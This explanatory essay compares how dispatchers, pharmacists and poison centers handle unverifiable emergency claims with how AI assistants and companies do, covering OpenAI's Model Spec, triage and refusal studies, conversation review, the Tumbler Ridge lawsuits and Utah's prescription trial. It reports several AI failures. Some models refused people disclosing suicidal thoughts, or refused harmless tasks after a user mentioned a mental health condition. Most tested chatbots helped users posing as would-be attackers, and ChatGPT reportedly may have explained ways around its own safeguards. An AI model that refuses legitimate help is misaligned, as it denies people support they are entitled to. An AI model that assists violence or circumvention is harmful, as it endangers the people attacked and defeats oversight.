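Pharmacists' refusals to dispense buprenorphine suggest that penalties can change behavior, but mainly by reducing whichever error they punish.

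### What would remain without punishment

If nobody could sue or discipline dispatchers, they would likely still have most of what they need to make good decisions. A trained dispatcher would still know that gasping is not normal breathing. Call-takers would still have to repeat the address under the protocol, a step that might have saved Amalia De Long. Supervisors could still review random calls, and might learn more from them, because staff who don't expect punishment have less reason to hide mistakes.

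A poison specialist can also call a toxicologist, and a crisis counselor can ask a supervisor before sending the police. Unlike a lawsuit, a second person may catch an error in time to correct it.

Some punishment is still necessary, because training doesn't help with a pharmacist who knowingly supplies dealers or a dispatcher who hangs up on callers out of spite. Immunity that ends at gross negligence allows such people to be punished while protecting those who made an honest mistake.

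The harder problem is who pays for training and reviews. Keating accused cities of "false bookkeeping" because victims bore the losses from bad policing and the city's accounts never showed them. A center that is immune from lawsuits can save money by cutting training and leave its callers to bear the risk. This is a good argument for holding the institution liable for its mistakes, even if the law protects the person who took the call.

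## How AI assistants respond to claimed emergencies

AI assistants get many of the same urgent requests as dispatchers and pharmacists, and developers try to decide in advance how their assistants should respond. OpenAI publishes its instructions for the models behind ChatGPT in its *Model Spec* (2025), and four of the rules matter most for requests an assistant can't verify. They come from the October 27, 2025 version, which OpenAI revised that December and again in August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list other small edits but no change to these four rules, so they probably still apply, perhaps in slightly different words.

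### Helping without taking charge

OpenAI requires its assistants to try to prevent imminent real-world harm, and developers and users cannot switch this rule off. The assistant should suggest safety precautions, give general advice, admit that it lacks training, and avoid being prescriptive. In one example, a user smells a strong gas leak in the kitchen. The approved reply says the user might consider leaving immediately and then contacting emergency services or the gas company. The disapproved reply gives a series of orders, the last of which is to try to turn off the main gas valve in the basement.

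Those orders could get someone killed, because the assistant can't see the house and may be sending the user toward the gas. But tentative wording can also be dangerous. Dispatchers learn to tell callers "We need to start CPR" because a caller who hears a suggestion may hesitate. OpenAI isn't entirely consistent about tone. When a stranger is lingering outside the user's home at night, the reply it approves lists immediate steps, starting with a call to emergency services.

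In the same example, OpenAI says the assistant should not tell the user that it is contacting the police, and calls doing so "overstepping". The statement would usually be false as well, because an ordinary chatbot can't phone the police. As in Amalia De Long's case, an empty promise of help can be worse than none, because a user who thinks the assistant has called the police may not call them. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which presumably supports the same point.

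### Asking about intent

If a request is ambiguous and no other rule forbids it, OpenAI wants the assistant to assume good intentions and help. The assistant should never ask about the user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. For example, if a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb of a given radius, the assistant should calculate it without asking whether the user plans to build one. If the user volunteers that they are building one, the assistant should refuse to do the same calculation.

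A poison specialist asks why a caller wants to know a dangerous dose, who would take the drug and whether anyone already has. The last two questions are compatible with OpenAI's rule because the answers change what help the caller needs. If someone has swallowed tablets, for example, the reply should be about treatment. Asking why could break the rule, but only if the assistant uses the reason to decide whether to answer.

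Asking users to explain their request is a weak defense against prepared liars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of honest users and 95% of malicious ones give an innocent explanation. Such an explanation then multiplies the odds that the user is honest by only 1.04 (0.99/0.95). The question also makes every honest user justify themselves.

This argument is weaker for suicidal users, who are often ambivalent and may tell the truth if asked. If 40% of them would admit their purpose (also an invented figure), asking would identify two in five of the people who need a different conversation. This is a good reason for 988 counselors to ask directly about suicide in every contact.

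OpenAI has a separate rule that the assistant should respond supportively when the context strongly suggests the user's life is in danger, even if the user hasn't mentioned suicide. In one example, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy an item that could be used for self-harm. The assistant should express concern and suggest a crisis line without saying where to buy the item.

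Here the assistant infers the danger from context, which helps with users who would deny it. But someone who wanted the item for an ordinary purpose gets a reply meant for a person at risk. Asking directly about suicide would help tell the two apart, and it wouldn't clearly break the rule on intent if the aim were to find out what support the user needs.

### Content that no reason unlocks

OpenAI allows no "good cause" exception for the content it restricts, which includes sensitive personal data and detailed instructions for causing serious harm. An assistant should not explain how to make a chemical weapon, even for research that seems legitimate, and a claimed emergency would not change that. Under the threshold rule, *F* is so large that no typed explanation could make *p* high enough. Emergency supply laws exclude most controlled drugs for a similar reason.

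People in real emergencies rarely need the content a flat ban would block, which limits the harm the ban would do. Someone who has breathed in a toxic chemical needs first aid, not instructions for making the chemical. The assistant may still give neutral facts about a dangerous subject.

An unverified claim can change the answer when the material is less dangerous. A user who claims to own a small shop can get a general list of shoplifting methods to watch for, while one who wants to get away with shoplifting gets a refusal. OpenAI accepts that some people will misuse the list, because refusing everything that could be misused would be impractical.

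OpenAI has measured how well its models follow the whole Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that GPT-4o complied on 72% of 596 test prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. The prompts describe simple everyday situations and average fewer than three for each of the 225 points they cover, so the results give little idea of how often a model breaks the rules on emergencies.

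### The ChatGPT Health test

An assistant makes an error of medical judgment when it believes the user but misjudges the danger. It makes an error of trust when it gives the user's claims too much or too little weight. The best-known test of an assistant in emergencies measures medical judgment almost entirely.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its assistant for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) appeared the following month and was the first independent safety evaluation of the system, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, each with one version that gave only symptoms and history and another that added test results or examination findings. The researchers collected 960 responses by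 running each of the 60 versions 16 times, varying details such as the patient's race and sex. The system had to choose one of four levels of care, from staying at home to going to an emergency department immediately.

In the main analysis, the system underrated the urgency in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Those responses covered only two scenarios, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, the buildup of acid in the blood that killed Kevin Houdeshell. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies separately, and the system underrated none of them.

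| Emergency | Responses | Rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 16 | 15 |
| Asthma attack, with test results | 16 | 13 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 | 0 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 16 | 5 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 128 | 0 |

The rate across all 192 responses is 17%, so the headline figure depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers count, and it does not show that the system misses half of all emergencies. However, asthma is common, and the system missed the asthma attack nearly every time.

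In its explanations for the asthma case, the system noted that carbon dioxide was building up in the patient's blood, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted this because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A typical nurse-line protocol doesn't allow this reasoning, because the first danger sign determines the level of care.

Nurse lines also err toward urgency on purpose, whereas ChatGPT Health erred toward intermediate levels of urgency. It overstated the urgency in 83 of 128 responses to nonurgent cases (65%), mostly by suggesting a routine doctor's visit, and sent none of these patients to an emergency department. In borderline cases where doctors would have accepted emergency care or a visit within 48 hours, it recommended the visit 73% of the time.

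One part of the test bears more directly on trust, because in some vignettes family or friends played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this raised the share of responses with a changed recommendation from 3.3% to 13.3%. Of the 40 changes, 21 were toward less urgent care and 19 toward more urgent care, and most stayed within what doctors considered acceptable. The reassurance seems to have made the advice less stable rather than reliably less cautious.

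### Suicide alerts and OpenAI's reply

ChatGPT Health can show a banner linking to the 988 Lifeline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared in only four. In one scenario, a 27-year-old said he had thought of a method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when he described only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the vignette added normal laboratory results, which do not indicate whether someone will attempt suicide.

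The banner appeared more reliably for a patient with no method in mind than for patients who had one, though crisis counselors would generally worry more about patients with a method. The banner is an unreliable safeguard because its appearance depends on irrelevant details. When it is missing, the written reply could still urge the patient to get help soon.

In Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Health Underestimates Medical Emergencies, Study Finds* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson called ChatGPT a work in progress and said ChatGPT Health was still available only to a limited group, with a waiting list. The spokesperson also objected that the study tested immediate decisions, whereas in real use follow-up questions from the user or the chatbot can change the assessment.

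That is a fair objection to the forced choice among four levels, since poison specialists and nurses also rely on follow-up questions. But questions might not have fixed the asthma case, in which the system identified the warning sign and then gave reasons to discount it.

### What users add to the errors

Real conversations may go worse than the vignettes. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite controlled studies in which people who consulted chatbots themselves left out symptoms and misapplied the advice, even when it was correct. A nurse on the phone can notice an incomplete answer and ask again, but a chatbot may reply confidently to a user who types two sentences.

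Errors at each stage compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of users mention the decisive symptom, the assistant then gives the right advice 95% of the time, and 80% of users follow it. Then 53% (0.7 × 0.95 × 0.8) of people with an emergency go to the right place for care because of the assistant. Raising its accuracy from 95% to 100% would add less than three percentage points, while getting 90% of users to mention the symptom would add 15.

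*Large language models for late-life depression* also found errors in several assistants. It compared 90 responses each from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot from ByteDance.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated too low | 10.0% | 15.6% | 22.2% |
| Rated too high | 7.8% | 8.9% | 11.1% |
| Complete response to a crisis | 12 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 4 of 30 |

All three assistants rated cases too low more often than too high, so they don't seem to err on the side of caution as nurse lines do. The difference was small for ChatGPT, but Doubao rated cases too low twice as often as too high. Most of the crisis responses from every assistant fell short of "complete", though such responses could still contain useful advice.

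### Refusing people who disclose suicidal thoughts

An assistant can also fail by treating a plea for help as a forbidden request. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models more than 3,000 social media posts, drawn from three collections, about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. An AI judge scored the replies, counting a reply as a refusal if the model declined to engage or offered only a referral or a generic response.

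Most of the models rarely refused. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, refused 21–28% of posts depending on the collection, Llama-3.1-8B refused 10–19%, and GPT-4o-mini refused 3–7%. These three are small or older models, while Gemini-3.8-Flash, the newest Google model tested, rarely refused.

Replies that engaged with the person could still be poor. The judge also checked for 29 possible problems, such as overlooking the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. Depending on the model, it found at least one problem in 18–64% of replies to posts from a Reddit forum about suicide.

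Goel and colleagues then tried two remedies. In one, they gave the models labels describing the suicidal themes in each post. Refusals fell, but on the Reddit posts the share of replies with problems rose significantly for four of the eight models and fell significantly for none. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate dropped from 12.9% to 1.2%, while its share of replies with problems rose from 55.5% to 71.8%.

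In the other, they gave the models a protocol written with clinicians. For each of three levels of concern, it set out how to acknowledge what the person had said, check their immediate safety and connect them with support. The protocol significantly reduced problems in 22 of 24 comparisons and reduced refusals among the models that had refused most. When the models got both the labels and the protocol, the judge found problems in only 2–3% of replies to the Reddit posts.

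Instructions on what to do therefore helped much more than information about what the post contained. Dispatch centers use scripts for a similar reason, since a dispatcher can recognize an emergency without knowing what to say next. But the protocol closely matched the judge's checklist, so the judge may have rewarded replies for following the protocol. The test also used single posts, so it can't show whether the protocol works throughout a conversation or helps anyone survive.

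The researchers also looked for the cause of the refusals. Without using any examples about suicide, they identified a pattern of internal activity that separated ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones. In Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, the same pattern predicted which disclosures the model would refuse. Suppressing it sharply reduced refusals, but in five of six comparisons it also increased the share of replies with problems. These models seem to refuse partly through a mechanism for blocking dangerous requests, and disabling that mechanism isn't enough to make their replies better.

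### Claims about who the user is

Poison centers tell callers who say they are nurses more than they tell other people, and one might expect AI assistants to do the same. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers added a stated profession to questions from various fields. A relevant profession nearly always raised the model's internal measure of the user's expertise more than an irrelevant one did. This internal measure may not affect how much the model tells the user.

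Other results show that a claim of authority can make models either more or less likely to help. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Adding an unverifiable claim of authority made the models refuse significantly more often. The effect was much weaker in German than in French, a difference that is hard to defend as a policy because a claim made in French is no more likely to be false.

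By contrast, *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) found that a false claim of professional authority made one small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, substantially more likely to answer risky questions about eating. Gemma-2-9B still mostly refused.

It isn't obvious whether a claimed emergency should make an assistant more or less willing to help. Anyone can type such a claim, so it should change the answer only if honest and dishonest users make it at different rates. Refusing more often would make sense only if dishonest users make the claim more often, which is possible for some dangerous subjects but unlikely for all of them.

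Pucci and colleagues also tested what happens when users disclose an eating disorder. They wrote 11,712 prompts for three small models, the third being Llama-3.1-8B. The models fully refused 0–5% of ordinary food questions with no warning sign. They refused 46–94% when the user disclosed an eating disorder or gave a misleading reason for asking. But they refused 0–16% of requests for highly restrictive diets from users who disclosed nothing. A clinician judged 71% of the reviewed answers to those requests unsafe.

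These models therefore reacted more to what users revealed about themselves than to the danger in what they asked for. That protects people who are open about an eating disorder but not the many who hide it. The clinician in this study judged every full refusal safe. This need not conflict with the research on suicidal disclosures, because declining to write a diet for someone with an eating disorder is different from declining to talk to them. The clinicians also cautioned that a good response needs empathy as well as safety.

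Larger models also respond to personal details, though less strongly. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested models on 176 multi-step tasks in harmful and harmless versions. Some prompts began with a short description of the user's job and hobbies, and others added one sentence saying the user had a mental health condition.

| Average score on harmless tasks | No description | Job and hobbies | Mental health condition added |
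|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.3% | 55.7% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.5% | 50.7% | 44.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.2% | 54.6% | 51.4% |

The scores measure how fully the model completed each task. Most of the decline came from describing the job and hobbies, which shouldn't matter either. Disclosing the condition lowered scores by another three to six points, and refusals of harmless tasks also rose. Yildirim calls the effects of disclosure modest and notes that not all of them remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The descriptions also made models somewhat less likely to complete harmful tasks, so the extra caution had some benefit.

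None of these studies directly tests whether assistants believe the right users in an emergency. Researchers could test this by keeping a medical question the same and varying only the urgency the user claims and the harm a false claim could do. A well-designed assistant should give first-aid advice whatever the user claims, and become harder to persuade as the possible harm grows. There seems to be no published test of this kind, so much more is known about whether assistants recognize emergencies than about whether they believe the right people.

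If an assistant gives even slightly less help to people who mention a mental health condition, users who learn this have a reason to leave it out next time. The assistant may then lack the detail that would have shown they were in danger.

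## What AI companies have in place of location, licenses and liability

An AI assistant can't trace a call or lose a license, but the company that runs it has partial substitutes. Its employees can read a worrying conversation, close the account, and contact the police or a relative. The company can also check who some customers are before giving them access, and people can sue it if things go wrong.

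### How OpenAI reviews conversations

OpenAI's software scans ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user is planning violence or breaking other rules. The company's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained reviewers then read what the software flags, along with the surrounding messages and the user's past behavior. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for a deeper investigation or ban the user. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Users can appeal a ban.

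This resembles a poison center's follow-up call more than a dispatcher's questions, because it generally happens after the assistant has replied. It can't improve the advice given to someone whose father has just collapsed, but it lets people make a second judgment about a dangerous user.

OpenAI treats suicide differently. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), the company said it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", to respect users' privacy. The 988 Lifeline, by contrast, requires counselors to send responders without consent as a last resort. OpenAI has since said it might contact the police in some cases involving teenagers.

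OpenAI has good reasons for its caution. It has no trained counselor in the conversation to try persuasion first, and evidence that involuntary visits save lives is thin even for crisis lines. More than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. Sending police to one in 100 of them would mean more than 10,000 visits a week.

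### Telling a parent or a friend

Since fall 2025, OpenAI has let parents link their account to their teenager's. If the software and a reviewer detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parents by email, text message or push notification. Parents can't read the conversations, and OpenAI shares only what they need to know to keep the teenager safe.

Adults got a similar option in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how a user can nominate one adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then decide whether to send the alert, and OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour. The alert contains only a notice that self-harm came up in a worrying way and a request to check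 in.

The user agrees to all this in advance, while they are well, which makes it much easier to defend than an unwanted police visit. A false alarm leads to an awkward phone call. A friend may also know where the user is, which OpenAI may not.

The feature doesn't help people who never set it up, and the loneliest users may have nobody to nominate. An hour is also far too long if someone has already taken an overdose, so ChatGPT still has to urge them to call for help themselves.

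Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, announced in 2025 that it would remove open-ended chat for everyone under 18. This avoids the need to judge which teenagers are in danger, but it also takes the service away from those who are not.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school and shot herself (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*).

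OpenAI's software had flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025, over conversations involving gun violence. Reviewers considered telling the police, but the company banned the account and told nobody. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

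O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may not mention the target, means and timing. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

This is an admission that the old threshold was too high for this case, but it doesn't settle where the threshold should be. Nobody outside the company knows how many harmless users the new criteria would also catch. The right threshold also depends on how likely a police visit is to prevent an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a needless visit does 1 unit of harm and an attack does 10,000, and that one in 1,000 of the users reviewers find worrying will attack someone. If a visit prevents one attack in five, *M* is 2,000 and the threshold is about 0.05%, so OpenAI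 should refer all of these users to the police. If it prevents one in 50, *M* is 200 and the threshold is about 0.5%, so OpenAI should refer only the more alarming ones.

The plaintiffs say the decision was not close. They claim that two employees who reviewed the account believed Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). If that is true, human reviewers identified the threat and the company overruled them.

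Seven families had sued OpenAI in California by September 2026, when 30 more plaintiffs joined them. British Columbia's premier blamed the new suits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province then sued too (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). OpenAI first argued that the California cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California.

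In November, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. The company argues that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, as it protects books and video games. One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, compares ChatGPT to a psychotherapist because California requires therapists to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

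That may be right about California law, but it is an uncomfortable position, because OpenAI's product can take on part of a therapist's role without the license or the duty a therapist accepts with it. The argument that won Amalia De Long's family their case would also be hard to use here, because the victims had never contacted OpenAI or relied on its help.

The judge does not seem to have ruled on the motion yet, but OpenAI has lost its attempt to keep Van Rootselaar's chat logs secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. The logs should show how much information the reviewers had. They may also show whether ChatGPT gave her instructions for getting around its safeguards, as Mother Jones reported.

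Companies can't rely on the assistant alone to stop such users. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten popular chatbots by posing as people interested in committing violence. Eight helped in more than half of their responses, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Only Anthropic's Claude consistently tried to talk them out of violence.

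### The objection to reporting users

Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes how furious many people were to learn in 2025 that OpenAI scans conversations and may report them to the police. Unlike someone who dials 911, a chatbot user may not want the authorities involved, because they may be venting or working on a novel.

OpenAI cites privacy as a reason not to report suicidal users, but it reports violent ones. This distinction is defensible, though it may seem inconsistent, because the possible victims of an attack have not agreed to bear the risk. But reporting has the same drawback as involuntary intervention by crisis lines. If angry users stop confiding in the assistant, it cannot calm them down, and reviewers see fewer warnings.

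False alarms can also be dangerous, as the Wichita shooting showed. A hoaxer could type threats from an account in someone else's name. OpenAI could reduce this risk by passing on its doubts along with the conversation, as dispatchers should.

The policy is hard to judge without knowing how often OpenAI uses it. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, governments made 146 requests for the content of users' conversations or files, and 28 emergency requests, between January and June 2026. The company does not seem to publish how many users it reports on its own initiative, or how many of them turned out to be dangerous.

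### Access for approved organizations

A company can also check customers before they ask for anything. In November 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to the public and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

Vetting users in advance helps by making it more likely that a request is genuine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that answering a malicious request does 199 units of harm and refusing a genuine researcher does 1. The company should then answer only if it is more than 99.5% sure the request is genuine. If 2% of the public who ask such questions are malicious, it should refuse them all. If vetting reduces the malicious share to 0.1% among approved users, it should answer them.

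A professional license does much the same for a prescriber who phones in an order. But a license belongs to one named person, while Anthropic approves organizations, so a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password receives the trust given to the whole organization.

Anthropic can withdraw a customer's access much faster than a licensing board can hold a hearing. But a customer that one AI company rejects can try another, whereas a pharmacist without a license can't solve the problem by changing employers. An AI company also earns money from the customers it approves, so it has less reason to be strict than an independent board.

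A stranger in an emergency can't wait for a company to vet them, but vetting could help the people that stranger turns to. If a company had approved a hospital or poison center in advance, the company's assistant could give staff there clinical detail that it should hesitate to give someone who only types "I'm a nurse."

### Utah's prescription trial

Utah is testing an AI system that renews residents' prescriptions, a decision normally reserved for licensed professionals. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs the system. State and federal law don't technically allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it won't intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

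Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), patients first prove their identity through an outside service. They then photograph the label or bottle, and the system matches the name and looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription network. Next it asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in the patient's health. It sends anything unusual to a physician, and patients can ask for a physician at any point.

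Many of the system's limits resemble those on a pharmacist making an emergency supply. It can only renew medicines already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days, and it can't renew controlled drugs. The trial covers 192 medicines, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The list attached to the agreement includes asthma inhalers but not insulin, so the system could not have renewed Kevin Houdeshell's insulin prescription.

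Physicians are meant to withdraw in stages.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician, for example because the patient needed new lab work (ACDIS, *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*). Physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations. A second review raised that to 97% (Yesil, 2026, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*).

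Without a physician, the system would have renewed about 6.5% of all requests (0.72 × 0.09) against the first reviewer's judgment, or about 2% after the second review. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, and the sample was small, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out. The state has begun an independent review.

About three months into the trial, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. That is reassuring but expected, since a physician had to authorize every renewal. Even if all 250 patients in the first phase come to no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1.2%. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the state thinks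 these weaknesses pose little danger to ordinary users. The state did not yet have solid evidence of benefits.

Doctors have objected to the trial. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling on the state to suspend it immediately. They complained that nobody had consulted them and warned that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state replied the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill in the first phase. That addresses the concern for the first 250 patients but not for later ones. The American College of Physicians (2026) has since urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

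Under the agreement, Utah promises not to discipline Doctronic, or the physician whose name appears on a prescription renewal, for relying on the AI within the rules. This removes the threat to the physician's license, but patients keep every right to sue, and the state can end the trial at any time. Doctronic reportedly has malpractice insurance that covers the AI, though the agreement doesn't seem to require it.

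### Who can be held liable

Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead and declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is protected speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. OpenAI's First Amendment argument in the Tumbler Ridge cases raises much the same question about whether chatbot output is protected.

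The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. A court has grouped several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single California proceeding, according to OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work*.

Some states have passed laws without waiting for the courts. California's Senate Bill 243 requires operators of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets people harmed by a violation sue. New York has a similar requirement, which its attorney general enforces. Another California law, Assembly Bill 489, prohibits AI systems from suggesting that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. Illinois bars AI from providing therapy on its own.

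The laws against posing as a professional protect users from trusting an assistant more than they should, but they don't make the assistant more competent. The rules on suicide protocols do more, because they require a company to decide in advance what its assistant should do, as the 988 policy does for counselors.

### Penalizing a company instead of a professional

A penalty on a company can protect many more people than one on a professional. Suspending a careless pharmacist doesn't make customers at other pharmacies safer, but if a verdict leads a company to fix how its assistant handles asthma attacks, every user benefits at once. The company also controls the budget for testing and review, so it can't save money on safety and leave an employee to take the blame.

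But the assistant itself has nothing to lose. A pharmacist who fears for her license may check a strange prescription again before filling it, whereas a lawsuit can change an assistant only through the people who train it, perhaps years after the harm. A regulator also can't easily remove one bad decision-maker and leave the rest at work, because withdrawing a model takes away its good advice as well.

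Companies also face the lopsided incentives that make pharmacists refuse buprenorphine. A family may sue if an assistant helps someone die, but a user it wrongly turns away will probably just leave. After a large verdict, a company's safest response may be to refuse more requests from all users.

The Tumbler Ridge cases could also discourage AI companies from reviewing conversations, because much of the case against OpenAI rests on what its reviewers saw. If courts punish companies for failing to act on warnings but not for failing to look for them, companies can protect themselves most easily by not looking. Courts could avoid this by considering, under negligence law, whether a company should have been reviewing such conversations at all. Legislators could also offer AI companies something like Florida's presumption in favor of medical dispatchers who follow recognized protocols, which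 would protect companies that review conversations well but not those that choose not to review them.

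## Whether rules made for single callers suit a system that answers millions

An AI company decides in advance what its assistant will tell a stranger in trouble. The people who write dispatch scripts and poison-center guidelines do the same for callers, so their rules look like a natural model for an assistant. There are three views on how well those rules would transfer.

One view is that scripts transfer well to AI assistants because they are meant to replace personal judgment. A dispatch protocol already tells staff to set aside a hunch that the caller is lying, so an assistant loses little by not hearing the caller's voice. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends written rules on similar grounds, arguing that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation and that specific rules settle many judgment calls in advance, so similar requests get similar answers.

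The opposite view is that services staffed by people work because they handle one caller at a time and keep a record that someone must defend. A nurse can notice that the script doesn't fit this caller, and a supervisor or a court can later ask her why she didn't follow it. Nobody seems to have published this whole argument, but computer scientists have studied what happens when one algorithm makes every decision, and philosophers have asked who is responsible for a machine that learns.

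On the third view, each rule transfers only where the safeguards it depends on exist. A dispatcher can believe a report of a collapse partly because an ambulance crew will soon check it, but an assistant that copied this trust would have no crew to send. OpenAI also gives a reason to hold this view when it acknowledges that an assistant rarely knows what safeguards exist outside the model.

### One answer for every sender

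Whoever sets an assistant's rules decides how it answers everyone who sends a given message. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people write that their mother has dementia, has wandered off and isn't answering her phone. This is true for 9,900 of them, while the other 100 are looking for someone who is hiding from them, such as a partner who fled.

The assistant could give advice on where to search and what to tell the police. Suppose this does 10 units of good for each genuine sender and 1 unit of harm for each false one. The assistant could also explain how to track the woman's phone without her knowledge. This adds only 5 units of good for a genuine sender, because the police can often locate a phone in an emergency. A false sender could do 1,000 units of harm with it.

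| Content | Good done for 9,900 genuine senders | Harm done by 100 false ones |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on searching and calling the police | 99,000 | 100 |
| Instructions for secret tracking | 49,500 | 100,000 |

The assistant should give every sender the search advice but withhold the tracking instructions, even though 99% of the senders are honest. The instructions would be worth giving only if fewer than about 50 of the 10,000 messages were false.

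The number of messages doesn't affect this result. Dividing every figure by 10,000 gives the threshold rule for a single caller, so a poison specialist with the same odds should make the same choice. But the specialist's caller will probably be honest, whereas the company can be almost certain that its rule will help dozens of stalkers.

The 1% is also hard to estimate. *Social Priors* (2026) asks language models what share of everyday requests are attempts to gain an advantage over other people, for example by deception. The answers show what a model assumes about its users, not how many of them lie.

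Scale matters more when the rule is wrong. Suppose any nurse has a 10% chance of misreading a certain kind of message. If many nurses share 10,000 such messages, they will misread about 1,000. If one model reads them all the same way and has the same 10% chance of being wrong, it will probably misread none, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it will misread all 10,000. Both average 1,000 errors, but the model's worst case is ten times that.

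Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent, less consistent judges would, because its failures are correlated. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) agrees that variety has an informational advantage, as long as the single algorithm is only about as good as each of those it would replace. A much better single algorithm might still be worth using despite the loss of variety.

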